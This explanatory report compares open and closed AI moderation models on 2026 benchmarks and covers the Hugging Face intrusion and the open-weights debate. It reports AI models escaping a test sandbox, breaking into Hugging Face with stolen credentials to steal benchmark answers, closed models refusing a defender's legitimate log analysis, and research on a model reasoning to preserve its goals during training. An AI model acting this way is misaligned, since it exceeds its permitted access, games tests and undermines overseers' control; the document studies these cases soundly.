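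The new CoPE is the exception. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, it needs all its parameters in memory, not only the active ones. They take up about 52 gigabytes, and Zentropi recommends a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A team with a gaming card could use the first version of CoPE, which needs about 18 gigabytes.

The team needs an engineer who can keep a Python service running and decide what the chatbot does if the safety model stops responding. It also needs someone who can write clear rules, label a few hundred messages and recheck the thresholds whenever the model or policy changes. Neither person needs to know how to train models. In a three-person company, two people could do this ongoing work alongside their other duties.

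Teams that work in languages other than English need more time for testing. Zentropi has optimised CoPE for US English, and PolicyLM-1B is also strongest in English. Calvi and colleagues tested Shieldstral in many languages, so it is probably the best of the three to try first.

A team without an engineer can use Zentropi's hosted version of CoPE, which has a free tier, but the team would have to send its users' messages to Zentropi. If Zentropi closed the service, the team could download the same model and run it elsewhere.

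## Two independent tests of open and closed moderation models

Most of the accuracy figures for these tools come from the organisations that make them. In 2026, two groups of researchers who sell no moderation products published their own comparisons. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which first appeared in June, tested 33 systems from 17 developers on requests to chatbots and on chatbots' answers. In September, Majumdar and colleagues released ModerationBench, which they built from real Bluesky posts. Both groups found the best open-weight models about as good as the closed ones they tried, but they came to nearly opposite conclusions about specialised guard models.

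### Bluesky posts under Bluesky's policy

ModerationBench contains 4,000 posts, many with images, in four sets of 1,000:

- random posts from everything people published between March and December 2025
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels such as "porn", "threat" and "rude"
- lookalikes, which are unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones
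- posts from verified institutions such as newspapers, universities and governments

Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled most of the disagreements. A post counted as unsafe if it deserved one of Bluesky's labels. By this standard, 84% of the labelled posts were unsafe, compared with 35% of the lookalikes, fewer than 3% of the random posts and none of the institutional ones.

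The models received versions of Bluesky's policy that varied in detail. The shortest named and defined the labels in 242 words. Longer versions added the reasons behind the rules, their exact scope, or both. For example, crude language aimed at an object rather than a person isn't "rude". Such details roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. They slowed gemma4, an open-weight model from Google, only from 61 posts a minute to 49.

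Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers wrote substitutes, many of them based on the documentation of Hive, the company whose scanner checks Bluesky's images. A platform that gave a model its real rules might get better results.

The researchers also tried showing the models past decisions instead of detailed rules. Google's closed gemini3.5 did about as well this way but cost 2.7 times as much, and gemma4 slowed to about ten posts a minute. Most operators will gain more from spending their time writing clear rules than collecting examples.

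### Scores that rest on 24 posts

The table gives the results on random posts with the full policy. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, which are consistent with a scored set of 988 posts, 24 of them unsafe. The original sample of 1,000 posts had 27 unsafe ones.

| Model | Weights | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsafe posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
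| gemini3.5 | Closed | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 16 | 13 |
| gemma4 | Open | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 16 | 22 |
| qwen3.5 | Open | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 15 | 19 |
| gpt5.6 | Closed | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 14 | 31 |
| Bluesky's own system | n/a | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

The best closed model, gemini3.5, and the best open one, gemma4, caught the same number of unsafe posts. The gap between 0.60 and 0.52 is entirely due to gemma4 flagging nine more harmless posts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 24 unsafe posts, a measured recall of 67% is compatible with a true recall of about 47% to 82%.

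The correct answers are uncertain too. The two annotators at first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than they eventually judged unsafe. Some posts have no obvious answer. When someone wrote that punching Nazis should be as American as apple pie, gemma4 classified the post as a threat and qwen3.5 classified it as safe political opinion. Two researchers reviewed cases where the models disagreed, and often disagreed themselves about which model was right. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the annotators was a professional moderator.

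The lookalikes give a more reliable comparison because about 350 of them were unsafe. On these, gemini3.5 had an F1 of 0.83, gemma4 0.81, gpt5.6 0.79 and qwen3.5 0.77. All four scored 0.92 on the posts Bluesky had already labelled. An operator would therefore have little reason to choose between gemini3.5 and gemma4 on accuracy.

Closed models also come with their suppliers' filters. With written rules, gemini3.5 refused to judge up to 0.7% of the labelled posts, and with example posts in the prompt, refusals reached 11.4%. None of the open models refused when Majumdar and colleagues gave them written rules. Refusals are awkward for a moderation team because the refused posts are often the ones that most need a decision.

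### What Bluesky's own moderation missed

ROOST's case study of Osprey gave no error rate for Bluesky. ModerationBench reports one for labels on posts, but it excludes spam, which the T-shirt rule targets.

Bluesky had labelled only three of the 24 unsafe random posts. Even allowing for the small sample, its true recall on such posts was probably below a third. Its precision of 1.00 means very little because it rests on those three posts. The labelled set is a better guide to precision, and annotators judged about one label in six there to be wrong. But that set has equal numbers of rare and common labels, so Bluesky's everyday error rate could be quite different.

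Chance may also have lowered Bluesky's measured recall in the random sample. About 1% of all posts in the period carried a label, so a sample this size should have had about ten, but only three of the scored posts were labelled. Even if ten had carried a correct label and the same 21 unsafe posts had gone unlabelled, recall would have been only 32%.

Recall was low because of how the system worked. Hive's scanner gave each image a set of scores, and AutoMod, Bluesky's old rules engine, applied a label only above a fixed threshold, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Hive scanned only pictures and video frames, so insults, threats and bigotry in text had to wait for a human moderator. Bluesky has since replaced AutoMod with Osprey, and nobody has repeated the measurement. Osprey makes rules easier to change, but it wouldn't improve recall if Bluesky copied the old thresholds.

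### How many copies would cover Bluesky

The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, which is about 3.7 million a day or 2,600 a minute. They ran gemma4 on a single Nvidia H200 chip, in batches of 50 posts, and it processed 49 posts a minute when each had both text and an image. At that speed, 53 chips would keep up with the average flow. If every post were text alone, about 37 would be enough. Evening peaks would raise the number, perhaps to 100.

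Assuming a rent of $3 an hour per chip, 53 chips cost about $3,800 a day. Running gemini3.5 over the 4,000 benchmark posts with the full policy cost $40.68, or about one cent a post. At that rate, covering all of Bluesky would cost $38,000 a day. The open model is then about ten times cheaper, not counting the salaries of the engineers who keep the chips running. But a small forum with 5,000 posts a day would pay Google about $50 a day, less than the $72 a day to rent one H200 that would sit mostly idle.

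### Why the guard models did badly on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues also tested two specialised guard models, both with open weights. Llama Guard 4, using its own fixed categories, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. Llama 4 Scout, the general model that Meta built it from, scored 0.44. Llama Guard caught 10 of the 24 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged 104 safe ones, while the general model caught 20 and wrongly flagged 46. Llama Guard also flagged 15% of the posts from newspapers, universities and other institutions, all of which were harmless.

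Meta trained Llama Guard to classify requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers using Meta's list of harms. That training doesn't fit a social network that labels rudeness and non-sexual nudity. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy raised its F1 to 0.24, mostly by removing false alarms. It still passed many insults, and many nude images, which it rated as not explicit enough. Training may not explain the whole gap between Llama Guard and Llama 4 Scout, because Llama Guard has 12 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion.

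Shieldstral, which Mistral designed to apply an operator's own rules, had the opposite problem. It caught 23 of the 24 unsafe posts, more than any other model in this comparison, but it also flagged 315 harmless ones, which gave it an F1 score of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general Mistral model.

Part of the cause is that Shieldstral had to answer ten questions about each post, and a single yes marked the post as unsafe. If the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of just 4% per question would flag a third of harmless posts. The researchers used Mistral's default threshold without tuning it on Bluesky posts, so the result is a reason to be cautious about using Shieldstral untuned, but it doesn't show how well a tuned version would do.

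### 33 systems on requests to chatbots

Waibl and colleagues tested how well models recognize harmful requests, the job Llama Guard was made for. Their main set has 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as self-harm, fraud and privacy, and 300 harmless ones. They deliberately left out borderline cases. They gave general models a one-line instruction to say whether the request was harmful, and used the guard models' usual input format.

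The researchers wrote some of the requests, took others from existing collections and generated the rest with an uncensored model based on one of Mistral's. In the first run, a small Mistral model had the best result by a wide margin, detecting 97% of the harmful requests. The researchers suspected it was recognizing the style of the related model that had generated some of them. After they paraphrased the generated requests, its score fell to 94%, and the other systems' scores changed little. Developers who test a guard model on text from their own language models risk inflating its score in the same way.

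The rows below are a selection of the 24 systems tested on requests.

| System | Type | Weights | Detection | False alarms | Delay | Cost per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Specialised | Open | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | Open | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | General | Open | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | Closed | 92.1% | 0.9% | 1.42 s | $0.39 |
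| Lakera Guard | Specialised | Closed | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | Closed | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Specialised | Open | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s | $0.08 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised | Closed | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | Open | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |

The top three models all have open weights, and Qwen3Guard's lead over the other two isn't statistically significant. Lakera Guard and OpenAI's moderation service are specialised but closed, and both did worse than several general models that anyone can download.

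GPT-5.2, a closed model, did reach the top group when the systems judged chatbots' answers. It detected 95.4% of the harmful answers and Qwen3Guard detected 95.8%, both with no false alarms. But GPT-5.2 took more than eight times as long and cost eleven times as much.

The one-line instruction and the choice of versions may have lowered the closed models' scores. The instruction suited some of them better than others, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5% with a longer one. The versions tested were fairly old or cheap, and neither ModerationBench nor BELLS-O includes the most capable closed models now on sale. But those would be slower and more expensive, and few companies would run them on every message.

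The results for OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, were mixed. In OpenAI's tests, it had followed written policies better than much larger general models. In BELLS-O, the smaller version did worse than gpt-oss-120b on plain harmful requests but much better than gpt-oss-20b, the general model OpenAI built it from. Gpt-oss-20b detected 62% of the harmful requests it judged and gave no usable verdict on a fifth of all requests, mostly because it refused. An open-weight model can refuse to judge harmful text as often as a closed one, but further training fixed the problem in this case.

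### Speed, cost and silent changes

The median specialised system ran about five times faster than the median general one. This somewhat overstates the difference, because Waibl and colleagues timed most guard models on their own hardware and most general models over the internet. Among systems run over the internet, the specialised ones were about three times faster.

Cost depends more on how an operator runs the model. The $0.13 figure for Qwen3Guard is based on a rented H100 chip handling one request at a time. When the researchers processed up to 512 at once on an older A100, the cost fell to less than half a cent per 1,000 requests. At that speed, one A100 could check about 5,800 short requests a minute, more than twice the number of posts Bluesky receives. The requests included no images and no 3,000-word policy, so Bluesky couldn't simply replace 53 copies of gemma4 with one copy of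 Qwen3Guard. But a model of this kind would make a good, cheap first stage in a cascade.

The researchers also compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's false-alarm rate on requests had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because its owner had updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate had fallen by 4.3 points, and the researchers couldn't find out why, since they had requested the same version. Qwen3Guard's detection rate had changed by 0.4 points. Some open models' results had changed more, but mainly because the researchers had changed their own settings, which they could trace. Users of Perspective API also had trouble with unannounced changes. An operator who has the weights can at least rule out a change in the model itself.

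### Requests in disguise

People sometimes disguise a harmful request to get it past a filter. On four collections of such requests, general models usually detected more than specialised detectors did. When harmless requests came in the same disguises, the typical specialised detector wrongly flagged 50% of them and the typical general model 14%. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless requests, so it was reacting mostly to the disguise.

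Among the usable systems, the closed GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% with 16% false alarms, and the open gpt-oss-120b detected 88.2% with 15%. The difference in detection is small but statistically significant. GPT-5.2 costs about $1.05 per 1,000 requests and gpt-oss-120b costs about $0.14, but gpt-oss-120b took about twice as long in this test.

The specialised systems in this test were five detectors built to spot manipulation. Waibl and colleagues didn't run Qwen3Guard or the other content filters on disguised requests, so the result doesn't show that those filters would fail. An open detector called PIGuard outperformed the general models on text that tries to hijack an AI system's instructions, finding 92% with almost no false alarms, while the best general model found 69%. The researchers had asked the general models about harm rather than hijacking, which probably explains some of the gap.

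### Why the verdicts on guard models differ

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that safety models are ineffective for moderating a platform, while Waibl and colleagues recommend them for content moderation because they are fast. Much of this conflict comes from the choice of models. ModerationBench includes two guard models, and only Llama Guard 4 appears in both tests. It did badly in both. In BELLS-O it came 20th of 24 and detected 42% of hate speech, which fits its tendency to let insults through on Bluesky. Qwen3Guard and the other leading guard models in BELLS-O have no ModerationBench score.

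Results also depend on the test material. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless requests in BELLS-O and about 11% of the harmless random posts from Bluesky. Clear-cut examples make every filter look better than it will in use, especially on strict settings. Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Its 94.9% detection rate comes from a strict setting that counts every controversial verdict as harmful, and the rate falls to 82.3% if those verdicts count as harmless. The strict setting caused no false alarms in BELLS-O because the set contains nothing controversial, but it could cause many on a social network full of political arguments.

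Harm is also much rarer on Bluesky, at about one post in forty, compared with three-quarters of the requests in BELLS-O. With 300 harmless requests, a measured false-alarm rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, about a third of Qwen3Guard's flags on Bluesky would be wrong.

A third comparison, *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), supports the warning about false alarms. It tested 15 general and specialised models on text, images, audio and video. It found that large general models could moderate well without special training, while guard models overreacted to suspicious wording, even when the content was harmless.

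These results are compatible. A chatbot company that wants to stop plainly harmful requests can save time and money by using a good small guard model. A social network with its own definition of rudeness should start by giving its written policy to a general open-weight model, then test whether any guard model does as well on the network's own posts.

### Languages, context and human reviewers

Almost all the requests in BELLS-O are in English. The random Bluesky posts come from users around the world, but Majumdar and colleagues give no scores by language, and 24 unsafe posts would be far too few to split that way. Majumdar and colleagues also didn't examine whether the models treat some groups of users more harshly than others. A platform in Nigeria or Poland would learn little about its own users from either test.

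In both tests, models judge each item alone. A model that sees only one reply can't tell friendly teasing from the tenth insult in a campaign, and ModerationBench doesn't follow links, so a model wouldn't see the gift-card scammer's page. BELLS-O leaves out conversations in which someone works towards a harmful request over several messages. Neither test used live traffic, where people change their wording once a filter starts to block them.

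The largest omission from both tests is human review. At its measured rates, gemma4 would flag about 143,000 Bluesky posts a day, 83,000 of them harmless. Reviewing each flagged post for 30 seconds would take about 150 full-time moderators. Bluesky could let the model apply mild labels by itself and send only serious cases to people, but neither test measured how often reviewers would catch the model's mistakes or just agree with it.

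## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the open model used against it

The models in those two tests only sort messages. People argue more fiercely about open weights when a model can also write code and attack computers. Both sides gained new evidence in July 2026, when closed models belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with an open-weight model after closed models had refused the work.

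### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) said in its July 21 disclosure that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, to find the limit of what the models could do. The models had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet by exploiting software flaws, then used more flaws and stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's production systems.

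The models did this to cheat on the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to ExploitGym and took them from a production database. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, attributes the incident mainly to a research model OpenAI kept for internal use.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI's security team had noticed strange activity on its side, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

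The intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but it was still checking whether the intruders had accessed customer data. OpenAI later found that its models had also accessed four accounts at other online services.

### An investigation that closed models refused

Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruders had done. It needed a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruders had touched and a way to separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the material to frontier models through commercial services, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The disclosure doesn't name these models, but in a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished, Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the company had first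 tried Anthropic's Fable 5. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

The refusals happened because a filter that reads only the text of a request can't check who sent it or why. Someone who asks a model what a malicious command does sends much the same text whether they are investigating an attack or planning one. OpenAI could relax the safeguards for its own test because it owned the models, but Hugging Face was a customer and had to accept the providers' settings.

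Self-hosting also avoided disclosing the stolen credentials that the log referred to, since the log did not have to be sent to an outside company.

The disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with analysing the attack, but according to some later accounts, the model was also used for containment. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says Hugging Face used it for both, and Jernite told CNBC much the same. Engineers contained the attack by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials, although the analysis may have helped them decide where to start. Hugging Face doesn't report how many requests the closed models refused or how accurate GLM-5.2's findings were. The case shows that an open model was useful in an emergency, but we can't tell from it how much worse the emergency would have been without the model.

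### Keeping weights private did not contain the models

Developers keep weights private partly so that outsiders can't download a model and remove its safeguards. In this case the developer had reduced the safeguards itself and then lost control of the models. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent that, which is a good reason to reject the idea that a model is safe because it is closed.

Publishing the weights would not necessarily have been safer. If OpenAI had released its research model, anyone could have run it without classifiers. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. A developer could not do that to copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

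### Could vetted access have solved the problem?

The closed models refused because their providers didn't know the user was a defender. A provider can fix that without publishing weights, by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for those it trusts. OpenAI had such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the incident. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

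Vetted access is a serious objection to treating the case as proof that defenders need open models. But a company has to be approved before an attack, and the intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, when few providers would be ready to vet a new applicant. Many small firms will never apply. Vetted access also wouldn't have kept the credentials in-house. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's service, it would have sent the log to the company whose models were attacking it, possibly without either company realising.

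A provider can also lose the right to serve its customers. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after receiving reports that people could get around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Access returned on July 1, as Shivam reported in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. Hugging Face detected its intruders only about two weeks later. If the attack had come in June, even a defender Anthropic knew well might have had no model to use if they depended on Fable.

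The June episode may also help explain why the safeguards were so strict. A provider that risks a government ban if attackers get past its safeguards has a strong reason to refuse doubtful requests, including some from defenders. David Sacks, formerly the administration's adviser on AI, blamed the guardrails for weakening Hugging Face's defence and argued that American models should be free to do whatever Chinese models do. Hugging Face, however, stated in its disclosure that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one.

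That advice is sound, but following it is more expensive for others than for Hugging Face, which already had the servers and specialists. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a company with little hardware could usefully analyse such an attack with a much smaller model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough for GLM-5.2, but neither gave test results. Defenders also need to check before an attack that their chosen model will answer, because open models can refuse too, as gpt-oss-20b often did in BELLS-O. If the model refuses, they can retrain or replace it.

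### The same models help attackers

GLM-5.2 would also work for a criminal who ran it. Supporters of open models accept this but think defenders gain more. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that two dozen other organisations signed, argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that wide access doesn't necessarily help defenders more and may well help attackers more.

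Amodei's main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Giving everyone the same model wouldn't balance the two sides, because the defenders' slowest steps happen in laboratories, factories and clinics.

Computer security is less one-sided, since the owner of a system can search it for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. The outcome depends heavily on how fast owners make repairs. If a model finds a flaw in an hour, an owner who can fix it that afternoon gains from having the model, but one who takes three months to install updates is worse off once attackers have it too. Anthropic sells closed models, and its own model had refused to help Hugging Face, so it has an interest in this argument. But its example is valid regardless of that interest,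 and neither the letter nor Nvidia's announcement addresses it.

On November 24, 2026, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they attributed the rise to attackers who took software that security teams had written to test their own defences and combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

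The rise is evidence against the simple claim that openness favours defenders. David Chismon, one of the officials, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, because nobody could yet rely on automated defences. But the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though those made with later tools may be harder to detect.

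The NCSC officials blamed open models and illicit resellers together, and the published accounts don't give the number of attackers who used each. Taking away open models would make little difference if most of the attackers using them could switch to a reseller, but it would make more difference if resellers are expensive or providers soon shut them down. A provider can at least ban a reseller's accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access, so a developer can't enforce them once it has published a model's weights.

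Other evidence on attackers' choices is mixed. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. Much of that documentation comes from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can monitor their own users. No company can see how people use a downloaded model, so the record probably understates the misuse of open models.

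The security company CrowdStrike has observed some of that misuse. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui described dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Loui also said the safeguards on older open models, such as DeepSeek's, are easy to overcome. In one case, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) broke into a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes, on very basic instructions.

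Closed models still lead in this kind of work. AISI found open-weight models further behind on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, than on narrow cyber tasks, though it considers the network comparison weaker evidence. The lead gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to find and fix flaws before attackers can find them with open ones. Some large organisations already have this advantage, which a small hospital lacks. Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, take part in Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations test Anthropic's Mythos model on security work.

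Whether to use a model that is already public is a fairly easy choice for defenders. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 either way, so a defender who avoids it only loses a tool. Whether to publish a more capable model is a harder decision because it depends on marginal risk, the risk the release adds beyond what existing models make possible. The Hugging Face case offers little guidance on that risk. Hugging Face needed a model that could interpret an attack log, which probably takes less skill than breaking into a company. If developers can weaken a model's ability to carry out attacks while keeping its ability to interpret logs, for instance by removing hacking material from the training data, defenders could get much of the benefit with less risk.

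### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In response to the intrusion, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026. Its members agree to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. According to Shivam, the alliance began with Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies. It had more than 120 members by August 4, when Amazon and Visa joined, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Members include Hugging Face, Mozilla, Mistral, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

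The alliance also has a political aim. In its announcement, Nvidia asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warns that blanket restrictions would leave defenders dependent on a few closed suppliers. It acknowledges that people can misuse open models or weaken their safeguards, and it recommends using open and closed models together. The Hugging Face case supports keeping some capable open models available, but not exempting every future model from restrictions. Nvidia doesn't say in the announcement what a government should do about a model that proves too dangerous to publish.

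Google and OpenAI backed the open letter but didn't join the alliance, and Anthropic supported neither. Meta signed the letter but doesn't appear on Nvidia's longer list of members. Z.ai is also missing from that list, although the alliance's main example relies on its model. The members want the United States and its partners to lead in open models, but Hugging Face chose a Chinese model when it needed one quickly.

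Nvidia benefits commercially when companies run their own models, since they have to buy or rent chips. In September, Forlini (2026) also reported on Nvidia's $13 billion acquisition of Hugging Face, the company in the main example. The disclosure of the intrusion predates the alliance and makes more modest claims than Nvidia does, so it remains the better source on what happened.

Members have contributed many tools since the launch, including these:

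| Member | Tool | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | NOOA | Makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit |
| Amazon | Cedar | Sets firm limits on what an agent may do |
| Cisco | Two Antares models | Help find known vulnerabilities in a company's code |
| Perplexity | Numbat | Detects, investigates and blocks agent activity on staff computers |
| Uber | Parts of ADR | Reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt to the result |

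Uber's ADR comes closest to what Hugging Face needed. Uber uses it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day across 30,000 machines, which is good evidence that it runs reliably, though Nvidia's summary gives no error rate. Some other contributions, such as Hugging Face's safe file format for model weights, are older than the alliance, so the alliance has added less than the length of the list suggests.

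Most of the tools also supplement a model rather than replace it, so a company that installed them all would still need something like GLM-5.2 to read its logs. Nvidia offers its own Nemotron family of models for agents. CrowdStrike reported 96% accuracy in an internal test of a small Nemotron model it had trained to write search queries for investigators, a much narrower job than reconstructing an intrusion. SpaceX's AI division has promised to publish the weights of its Grok models.

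Anyone can contribute to an open project, including people who want to plant malicious code in a security tool. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, raised this risk in IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* and expects more projects to sign their code cryptographically. A signature lets users check that nobody has altered the code since it was signed, but someone still has to review the code before signing it.

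The alliance's most original proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation put out for public comment on August 4. Companies would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would warn those affected, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish advice based on the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July, and five days later OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. A confidential channel might have connected the two companies sooner, but only if OpenAI had used it, and OpenAI is not on Nvidia's list of alliance members.

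## The July 2026 letter on open weights and the replies

Nvidia published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* three days before it announced the alliance. The letter urged the US government not to restrict models that anyone can download, and its signatories argued that open weights make AI safer as well as cheaper. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputed part of that claim, and the White House, Congress and outside writers soon joined the debate.

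### Kimi K3 and the threat of restrictions

The letter followed the July debut of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. It was also the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. But in *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind the best closed models and would do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

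Officials in Washington were also angry about how Moonshot might have built it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of prompts. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's skill with much less computing.

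The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a joint British and American test supports the distillation charge. K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing software exploits, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have been trained on few good examples of hacking. But this is weak evidence, because a developer could build a model that is poor at hacking without distillation. Thezvi thought distillation was clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it.

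In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Some officials were reportedly also considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter was a response to this talk, although, as Shepard (2026) noted, it didn't mention China or Moonshot.

### Who signed, and when

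Reports disagree about whether OpenAI signed the letter, because the list of signatories changed over a weekend. On Friday, July 24, the letter had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face. That day Constantin (2026) correctly reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. By Saturday OpenAI had signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. On Monday Axios reported that Google had also signed. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

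Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that open models run on, and others rent out computers or host models. DoorDash, a delivery company, told congressional investigators that it had deployed several Chinese models. The length of the list is therefore better evidence of how many businesses use or serve open models than of how safe those models are. Support from OpenAI and Google is more interesting because a crackdown would hurt their competitors, but both signed only after abstaining at first, and OpenAI publishes some open models of its own.

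### The safety argument

The signatories argue that closed models can be breached, misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few such models, each is a single point of failure. They say open models let many researchers examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', which was the point in dispute in the Hugging Face case.

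The signatories compare this with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison works better for finding problems than for fixing them. A programmer can read open-source code, correct the faulty line and send the correction to users, who want to install it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. A developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal who prefers the old one will keep it.

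NVIDIA and its co-signatories asked the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They wanted safety rules to address "real and demonstrated harms" rather than rest on the assumption that closed models are safer. They asked for targeted measures against unlawful copying through distillation, because developers also use the technique legitimately to improve and test their own models.

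### What outside researchers can inspect

Two studies from October 2026 help test the claim about research. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, the safety lab Apollo Research found that an open-weight model from Z.ai occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them.

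To find this, a researcher has to read the model's reasoning as well as its final answers. Anyone who runs GLM-5.3 can see all its written reasoning. Closed developers have a motive to hide their models' reasoning, because competitors can use it for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped people extract Claude's reasoning. Measures like this can also make a study like Apollo's harder to do through an ordinary customer account.

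A closed developer could still have given Apollo what it needed. OpenAI ran Apollo's evaluations on one of its own experimental models and published excerpts of the reasoning, some of which showed the model trying to work out which behaviour the test rewarded. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has also said it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. But the developer decides who gets such access and can end it, and OpenAI chose which excerpts to publish.

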